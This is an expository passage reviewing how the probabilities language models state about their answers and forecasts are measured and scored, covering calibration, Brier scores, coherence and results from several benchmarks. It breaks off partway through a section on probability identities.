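# Calibration and distortion in the probabilities that language models state

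## What a stated probability is and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Users often want to know how far to trust an answer, and one way to find out is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The number ("90%") or phrase ("very likely") it gives is its stated probability, which much of the research literature calls verbalized confidence. Users can also ask for the probability of an event, such as a bill passing, in which case the stated probability is itself the answer.

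Suppose someone asks a model what year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and how sure it is. The model answers "1494", which is correct, and "90%". The stated 90% is one possible measure of the model's confidence. Another is the token probability. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and someone with access to these figures can look up the probability of "1494". A third measure is agreement among samples. If the model is asked the question twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and gives 1494 fourteen times, the agreement is 70%. The three figures may differ, and none of them is by definition the probability that 1494 is correct.

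### Why the three figures differ

A token probability measures how likely a model is to write a particular string of text, but the person asking wants to know how likely a claim is to be true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) drew this distinction in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, where they trained a model to write down its confidence. A model might give "1494" a probability of 0.5, "7 June 1494" 0.3 and "In 1494" 0.1. All three make the same claim, so the claim has a total probability of 0.9, even if the string the model writes has only 0.5. One can add up the probabilities of the paraphrases when the answer is short, but a complicated claim has too many paraphrases to list.

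An answer's probability also shrinks with each token added, because it is the product of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore use the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here and does not fall merely because an answer is long. They also point out that a token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer can receive different values after a bare question and after a prompt that also asks for a confidence. To avoid the paraphrase problem, Lin and colleagues appended "True/false:" to the finished answer and measured the probability that the next token was "True".

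The model generates its stated confidence in the same way. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that after "Confidence:" the network has a probability for each number it could write, but the reader sees only the number it produced. Some researchers also recover the probabilities of the other numbers. One measure in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the ten digits that could follow "0.", assigns each the midpoint of its interval, and averages the midpoints, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the digit 9 has probability 0.7 and the digit 6 has 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86, although the model would usually write a number in the nineties. This measure uses the token probabilities of the confidence statement, not those of the answer.

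Using agreement among samples to measure confidence assumes that a confident model should give stable answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model that learned a false date in training may repeat it in all twenty of twenty samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* uses "self-consistency" to mean the average stated number within the majority answer, while other work uses it to mean the size of the majority, so readers need to check which meaning a paper intends.

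One large practical advantage of stated probability is that any system that writes text can write a number, whereas companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, *Confidence Bench*, 2026). When the model writes a word instead, somebody has to convert it to a number. Lin and colleagues used five words, from "lowest" to "highest", gave each an interval 0.2 wide and scored it at the midpoint, so "medium" counted as 0.5. Ordinary phrases such as "likely" have no agreed midpoint, and for over half a century researchers have studied how people interpret them (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026).

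### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the standard illustration: if a forecaster says 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of those days. For a model's answers the condition is

Pr(answer correct | stated probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

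Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer stated at 90% doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A well-calibrated model should get about one in ten such answers wrong.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states a probability of 90% for each, and gets six right. Its average stated probability is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.60, so the calibration gap is 0.30 and the model is overconfident. If it had stated 60% for each answer, the gap would be 0 and the model would be perfectly calibrated on this batch. But those probabilities would not help a user decide which answers to check, because they would be the same for the six right answers and the four wrong ones.

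A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the degree to which stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. Stating the same probability for every answer, whether 60% or 90%, produces only ties and therefore an AUC of 0.5, the value for pure chance. If the model instead states 80% for five of ten answers, four of them right, and 40% for the other five, two of them right, it is still calibrated and its AUC rises to 0.71.

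The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the measure familiar in machine learning and credits it to work by Naeini and colleagues from 2015. One sorts the answers into bins by stated probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the absolute difference between average stated probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

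ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average stated probability in bin|.

With all ten answers at 90% there is one occupied bin, and ECE is 0.30.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model states 90% for five answers and 30% for another five, and three of each five are right. If the two groups have separate bins, the stated probability differs from the accuracy by 0.30 in each bin, so ECE is 0.30. If all ten answers share one bin, the average stated probability and the accuracy are both 0.60, so ECE is 0. A single bin is an extreme case, but papers do bin answers differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Lin and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adds an eleventh bin for answers stated at exactly 100%. A small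 difference between two papers' ECE values may therefore mean little.

ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, because it takes absolute values. A model that states 90% for ten answers and gets six right has an ECE of 0.30. An underconfident model that states 60% for ten answers and gets nine right has the same ECE. Michael and colleagues therefore also report a signed figure, average stated probability minus accuracy, which is +0.30 in the first case and −0.30 in the second. A reader needs both measures, because the signed figure is zero in the example with 90% and 30%, where the errors in the two halves of the answers cancel.

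### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. For the ten answers at 90%, each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. At 60%, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36, and the score is 0.24.

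The score has its origin in weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would adjust their forecasts to suit whatever system graded them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, offered a score that would give them no reason to do so. (His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and is therefore twice as large as the one now usual.) The reason it works takes one line. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

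q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the probability the model states. The other term is smallest when p = q, so the best policy is to state the true chance. The ten answers fit the formula exactly, since 0.33 equals 0.24 plus the square of the 0.30 gap.

A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition, in which S(P, Q) is the expected reward of a forecaster who believes Q and reports P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as large as S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the maximum. The Brier score is a penalty rather than a reward, so the inequality is reversed. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred,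 so stating 100% and being wrong gives an infinite penalty.

The plain difference |p − y|, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule. Under that penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.48 if it stated 60% but only 0.40 if it stated 100%, so it would score better by exaggerating. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, and a model can bring it to zero without using any information about individual cases. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of 0.

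The table sets the measures side by side for ten answers of which six are right, with ECE computed in ten equal bins.

| Stated probabilities | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% for the six right, 95% for the four wrong | +0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

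The model in the bottom row has the worst Brier score, but it discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers. Anyone who noticed the pattern could easily correct its probabilities by reading 99% as "right" and 95% as "wrong". Relabelling could not separate right answers from wrong ones for a model that always states 60%, because both get the same number.

Brier scores also need a baseline, because the term q(1 − q) depends on how uncertain the questions are. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases. A common baseline is the expected score from picking an answer at random and stating the true chance of being right. On a question with four options, that chance is 25% and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use.

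### Coherence

Unlike the measures so far, coherence can be checked without knowing the outcomes. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the probability of "A and B" may not exceed that of A. The probabilities of mutually exclusive options that cover every case must add up to 100%, a condition Brier included in the original definition of his score.

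The simplest check is the complement sum: the probability stated for an event plus the probability stated for its negation. If a model states 70% for "the bill will pass" and, in a separate conversation, 45% for "the bill will not pass", the complement sum is 115%. At least one of the two numbers is wrong, and one can know that before the vote. (Another measure of incoherence is the profit that a bettor could lock in against the stated odds.)

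Over many events, the check can also reveal poor calibration. If researchers ask about each event and its negation, exactly half of those statements will come true. An average complement sum of 115% means an average stated probability of 57.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too high however the events turn out. A model can be coherent and still be overconfident, for example if it states 90% for each of ten events and 10% for each of their negations, and only six of the events happen.

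Some evaluations remove incoherence before scoring. When the probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question do not add up to 1, Michael and colleagues divide each by the total, so that 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. This is sensible when the aim is to measure calibration, but the scores then describe the corrected numbers rather than the originals that a user would see.

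### Random error, uniform overconfidence and distortion by wording

A stated probability can go wrong in several ways that look alike in a summary score and call for different remedies.

Random error, which has no preferred direction, can look like bias. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 40% chance of being right and the other half have an 80% chance. The model states a probability that is randomly either 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Then 80% of the answers stated at 100% are right, as are 40% of those stated at 20%. The model seems overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, and its ECE is 0.10, although its errors average to zero. Michael and colleagues discuss a similar effect in research on human judgment, where noise alone can make people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If the errors are independent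 each time the model is asked, averaging its stated probabilities over repeated attempts reduces them.

Uniform overconfidence shifts stated probabilities upward by a fixed rule, so that, for example, claims stated at 90% are right 60% of the time. Averaging doesn't correct this, but a correction table that replaces 90% with 60% does. Discrimination stays the same as long as the corrected probabilities keep their order.

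Distortion by wording is harder to correct. Framing here means a change of wording or context that leaves the event and the relevant evidence unchanged, such as asking whether a bill will fail instead of whether it will pass. If the implied probability changes, it depends partly on the form of the question. A single correction table cannot fix this, because 70% under one wording does not mean the same as 70% under another. Repeating the identical prompt doesn't help either, since the same distortion affects every repetition. In a test that uses one wording throughout, the distortion will look like ordinary overconfidence or underconfidence, and in a test that mixes wordings, it may average out. Detecting it requires comparing answers to the same question asked in more than one form.

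Elicitation is the whole procedure for obtaining a stated probability, including the prompt, the scale, the order of the questions and how many go into one prompt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that the probabilities in their benchmark may partly reflect how models follow instructions or how the prompt frames the task.

### How the models are trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Its penalty at each step is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Because this scoring rule is proper, pretraining favours token probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in text of that kind. These are frequencies of wording, so if writers often repeat a false date, a network that predicts their text well will give that date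 a high probability.

A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), one completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then produces fragments of web pages. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn such a model into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the model learned to predict them, using about 13,000 prompts.

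Demonstrations are expensive, and it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Labelers see several answers to the same prompt and rank them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. In the usual design, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lays out, developers read that number at the last token of the answer, and the preference labels may come from people or from another language model with suitable instructions. For each pair of answers the training loss is

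loss = −log σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), the sigmoid function, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

The sigmoid of the difference is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler prefers the chosen answer, so this loss is also a logarithmic score, applied to the labeler's choice. Suppose a labeler chooses between "1494, 90% sure" and "1494, 60% sure". The loss depends on which answer the labeler picks. Whether 90% or 60% is closer to the model's actual success rate on such questions can affect the reward only through what labelers know and care about.

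In the last stage of RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program replaces the reward model and checks answers to mathematical or coding problems. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it doesn't depend on whether the model stated 55% or 99%, unless the developers add a term that scores the stated probability.

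## Tests against known answers and real outcomes

Researchers can check stated probabilities by asking questions whose answers they already know, or by asking for forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Known answers are easy to collect, but they may have been in the model's training data. Forecasts avoid this problem if the event happened after the training data was collected, but each event happens only once.

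In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tried several ways of prompting and sampling language models and found that the models' stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models were better calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues credit the finding of overconfidence to this work.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench consists of 200 multiple-choice questions in four groups of fifty. One group requires picturing a physical scene, such as where a marble is after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down onto a table. Another consists of calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option. Questions in the third group ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The last fifty are meant to be unknowable to anyone who wasn't there, such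 as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. They put each one to 15 models three times and asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining in the prompt that 25 means a random guess. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. The table gives some of the results. Its fourth column is the Brier score that each model would have received for stating its own overall accuracy every time.

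| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
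| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about as often as the volunteer, but its Brier score was twice as high. The model would have scored equally well by stating 69% for every question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating the same probability every time. Most of its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and the answers it rated above 80% were often wrong.

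Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but even a well-calibrated model can do that. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.21, whereas random guessing gets a fairly low penalty when the stated confidence matches its low accuracy. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored better than they would have by always stating their own average accuracy, so their stated probabilities carried some information.

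Claude Opus 4.6, the best-calibrated model, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, the stronger models tended to state 25% but were right far more often than that. Presumably some of these facts are easier to guess than intended, although the volunteer got only 28% right.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, and was 0.121 at high effort. The difference between standard and high effort is smaller than the variation between runs.

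The small differences in ECE deserve even less weight. On 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.07, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. The exact figure depends on how evenly the answers spread over the bins. The volunteer and the best few models score in or near that range.

Refusals complicate the comparison. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models declined many of the word questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. The researchers counted each refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. But this also credits a model with a sensible probability that it never stated.

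### Difficulty and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and registered their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models gave their chosen answers a probability of 88%, and 79% of those answers were right. Results differed widely between question sets, for example between SciQ, which contains school-level science questions, and LSAT-AR, which contains logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

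| | LSAT-AR: stated | LSAT-AR: right | SciQ: stated | SciQ: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 36.0% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.5% | 38.4% | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.4% | 45.3% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 95.3% | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-o3 | 81.5% | 96.5% | 82.7% | 98.1% |

Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on SciQ, but GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points on the logic puzzles, so testing on either set alone would have been misleading. Psychologists have documented this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People are most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does. Between SciQ and the logic puzzles, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 61 points, while its stated confidence fell by 6.

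Difficulty also depends on the model. The puzzles that were too hard for GPT-4o were easy for GPT-o3, which was underconfident on them by 15 points. A benchmark's average overconfidence therefore depends on which questions were chosen and how hard they are for the models tested, as well as on any general tendency of the models to overstate their confidence.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They tell the model an American's sex and current age, then ask it to guess the age at which the person will die and how likely that guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Widening the range makes the task easier without changing its subject.

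The researchers calculate the correct probability from the death rates that the US Social Security Administration publishes. For a guess of 78 and a range of 5 years, they take every age from 73 to 83, multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, and add up the products. Each stated probability thus has a number to match, and nobody has to wait for a death. (The tables apply the death rates of 2022 to a whole lifetime, so they are themselves only an estimate for someone who is 25 today.)

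For the 1-year range, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The errors were mainly in the models' confidence, since their guesses were good. Most models' answers had a 53 to 55% chance of being right on average, compared with 56.8% for the best possible answers.

To compare models, the researchers measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that it doesn't rise, and a model that stated the same probability however wide the range would have a slope of 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and stated about 80% on average. The slope was 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The five models sold as reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the other six averaged 0.732. The reasoning models also rounded less. Multiples of 5% made up 61% of their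 stated probabilities, compared with 91% for the other models.

Random error can produce a hard-easy pattern, especially when researchers classify a question as hard because the models got it wrong. LifeEval avoids that problem because death rates determine the difficulty before any model answers. The limits of the probability scale still contribute to the pattern, since when the true probability is 9.6%, a stated probability can be at most 9.6 points too low but as much as 90 points too high.

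A model's answers for the four ranges also imply a rough distribution over ages. On average, this distribution puts too much probability on ages within a year of the guess and too much on ages more than 20 years from it (19.5%, when the true figure is 8%). Whether the model looks overconfident therefore depends on the range. A single yes-or-no probability can't show this, which is a reason to ask for whole distributions, as the benchmark OpenEstimate does for numerical quantities.

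The Social Security tables are public, and some models had probably seen them. Michael and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning behind each answer and look for figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of such figures in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3, so the good calibration of these three may come partly from memory. But it found such evidence in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was also low, at 0.180. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers with no sign of the tables. They ran no such check for SciQ, whose answers are also public. If models had memorised some of those answers without raising their stated confidence to match, that would help explain why they look underconfident on SciQ.

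### Confidence in a model's own answers

For HaluEval, one of their question sets, Michael and colleagues showed each model an answer it had not written, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They had chosen the answers so that about half were false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average probability of 95.7% and GPT-o3 stated 53.8%, while 52.1% of the answers were correct.

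Telling a model that an answer is its own may itself raise the probability the model gives that answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and placed each of the four options in turn in a conversation with the model, once as the assistant's reply and once as part of the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how likely the option was to be correct.

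When answering with percentages, six open-weight models gave an option a probability that was on average 18 points higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. When the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the average difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. One would expect the opposite if the models were mainly deferring to the user.

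The four probabilities for a question should add up to 100%. When the options were in the assistant's turn, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the options to the user's turn removed only part of the excess, leaving average totals between 135% and 243%.

Most of the "own" answers in the MMLU test were options that the model would not have chosen. In an ordinary conversation, a model giving an answer is some evidence that the answer is right, so a higher number may be partly justified. The researchers also tested school mathematics problems using answers that the models had produced themselves, and the difference for percentages was 10 points. This difference is harder to justify, because the answer was the same in both versions and so any evidence from the model's choice was available in both.

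An answer's content also affects the stated probability, apart from the answer's place in the conversation. Kim and Kang gave models wrong answers to rate, always placing them where the model's own guess would appear. On average, the stated probability was 4.4 points higher for a wrong answer the model had given earlier than for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

### How far the results depend on elicitation

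Kim and Kang's main experiment compares stated probabilities with token probabilities, a comparison on which earlier studies disagree. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated probability and the judgment of whether that answer was correct fixed. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability.

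The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones worse than stated probabilities did after the bare question, but better after the full prompt. Their average AUC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the stated probabilities was 0.702 throughout. By ECE, the prompt changed which of the two measures was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

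Most of the change in AUC came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, removed the stated probabilities' average advantage. Comparisons of stated and token probabilities therefore mean little without the exact prompt. Michael and colleagues had a similar problem. Their models reasoned before answering and often wrote "the answer should be C" in that reasoning, so the token probability of C was then bound to be high.

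Stated probabilities also depend on small details, such as how a correct answer is written. Many trivia questions have answers that can be written in several accepted ways. When Kim and Kang supplied a listed alternative instead of the standard form, the models stated probabilities 11 points lower on average, though both forms were correct. When they supplied a plausible wrong answer, the probabilities were only 6 points lower than for the standard form. These wrong answers were hard to spot because other models had given them as their own. Answers taken from unrelated questions received only 18%.

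The rule for marking answers can change a model's measured overconfidence even if its responses stay the same. Kim and Kang normally marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. When they required an exact match instead, accuracy fell by about 11 points on three of the four question sets. Every model's stated confidence was already above its accuracy on those sets, so measured overconfidence grew by the same amount.

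The direction of the error can be more stable than its size. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The questions were hard for the models, since a 60-point gap is possible only if accuracy is 40% or lower. Asking for a percentage in a differently structured question left every model overconfident and changed the gap by less than 10 points for four of the five. Stated confidence seems to depend less on the prompt in larger models, which gave more consistent numbers when *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale and replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty".

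### Forecasts of real events

A misread instruction can distort results more than any of these details, and one forecasting benchmark seems to contain such a case. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Nel gave five models 300 questions that the exchange settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Each model answered yes or no and then rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

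Nel's main result is an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that reasoning makes calibration worse, but the ECE ranking may mainly measure which models followed the instruction to state the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2's accuracy and the reported balance between its right and wrong "yes" answers imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have written "no, 90" to mean that it was 90% sure of "no", and the scoring counted this as a 90% probability of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, and Claude Opus 4.5 shows little of it.

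Nel also reports each model's average confidence in the more likely direction, counting both 10 and 90 as 90% confidence. This figure is much less sensitive to the misreading.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when confidence was above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
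| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

All five models were still overconfident, by 4 to 16 points. They were also not very good forecasters. Only 40% of the events happened, so always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly used the scale as instructed, was too extreme at both ends. Of the 36 events it put below 10%, 7 happened, and of the 20 it put above 90%, 14 did.

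Newer models that can look things up do better. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions about events that were undecided on 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The outcomes were known by the time of the test, so the models could search only an archive of pages captured before July and web pages that another model had screened for later information.

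With both sources, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of up to about 0.06 by chance on this many questions, so GPT-6 Astra's figure is compatible with perfect calibration. Chance is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's higher figure, though ECE does not measure the direction of that model's errors. Access to the sources lowered ECE for seven of the eight models that used them.

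The forecasts were well calibrated but not sharp. Wang and colleagues report rescaled Brier scores, which convert to 0.173 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.181 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the standard scale. Someone who knew that 62% of the events happened and stated 62% every time would have scored 0.236. On about a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without research. All the models shared some of these errors. For example, published forecasts of one film's opening weekend were all too high, and the models that read them made the same error. Averaging several models' forecasts can't correct an error that they all share.

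On 54 questions that also had a market on the prediction site Polymarket, six of the eight models scored close to the market price. But the markets may not have been a demanding standard, because half of the 33 markets from which the researchers took questions had attracted less than about $10,400 in total trades.

The main worry with questions about the past is that the outcomes may have leaked to the models. Without research, the best model did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so the models probably hadn't learned the outcomes in training. The archive, which cannot contain later news, provided about four fifths of the benefit of the two sources together, so leaks through the imperfect screening of web pages can't explain most of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they knew the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions.

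Live benchmarks, such as ForecastBench from 2024, rule out leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Nel notes that expert human forecasters clearly beat the best models of that time on ForecastBench, and describes the benchmark as focusing more on accuracy than on calibration. Scores take weeks or months to arrive, and Wang and colleagues point out that scores from different periods aren't comparable because the questions change.

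Sports produce many outcomes quickly. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tests four models on 104 matches, all played after the models' training data ended. The models also placed simulated bets at real odds, with returns ranging from -18% to +10%. Profit is a poor measure of calibration because it also depends on the odds and on how a model chooses its bets.

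None of these designs can check a single forecast. Suppose one model had stated 70% for the question about UK growth and another 40%. The quarter happened only once, and either outcome is compatible with both numbers. Both models could even be perfectly calibrated over all 287 questions. LifeEval can compare a stated probability with the right one because the deaths of many people of the same sex and age supply a frequency. For one quarter's growth, the frequency depends on which other quarters or countries someone chooses to count as similar. A market price can't serve as the right probability either, because it is another forecast.

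A model can be calibrated over all the questions in FABench and still overstate probabilities in geopolitics and understate them in health. Calibration within a field would be more useful to a reader interested only in that field, but the nine fields have between 13 and 77 questions each, and the smaller ones have too few to measure it.

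## Tests of whether the probabilities agree with one another

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any outcomes, as long as they know the logical relations between the events. They can therefore apply the test to questions about the distant future, or to questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Probability identities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method that psychologists use on people. They took 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They asked four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2) for the probability of A, of B, of "A and B", of "A or B", and of each event without the other. They then combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero if the answers are coherent. Two of these are

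Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z3 = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Z1 has two plus terms and two minus terms. Z3 has one more plus term than minus terms, and some of the other expressions have two more. In people's answers, the balanced expressions average close to zero, those with one extra plus term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as high as those with one. The language models showed the same pattern, though the larger models deviated less.

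A pull on every probability toward 50% would produce this pattern. The pull cancels out in a balanced expression but leaves a remainder in an unbalanced one. In the extreme case, a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0 on Z1, 0.5 on Z3 and 1 on the expressions with two extra plus terms.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pull with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. It holds that a person judges an event by drawing N imagined cases, counting those in which the event happens, and combining the count with a prior expectation centred on 50%. If θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, then

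average judgment = θ × N ÷ (N + 2β) + β ÷ (N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying 90% becomes 83% and an underlying 10% becomes 17%. Z3 then averages 0.083, although the underlying probabilities are coherent.

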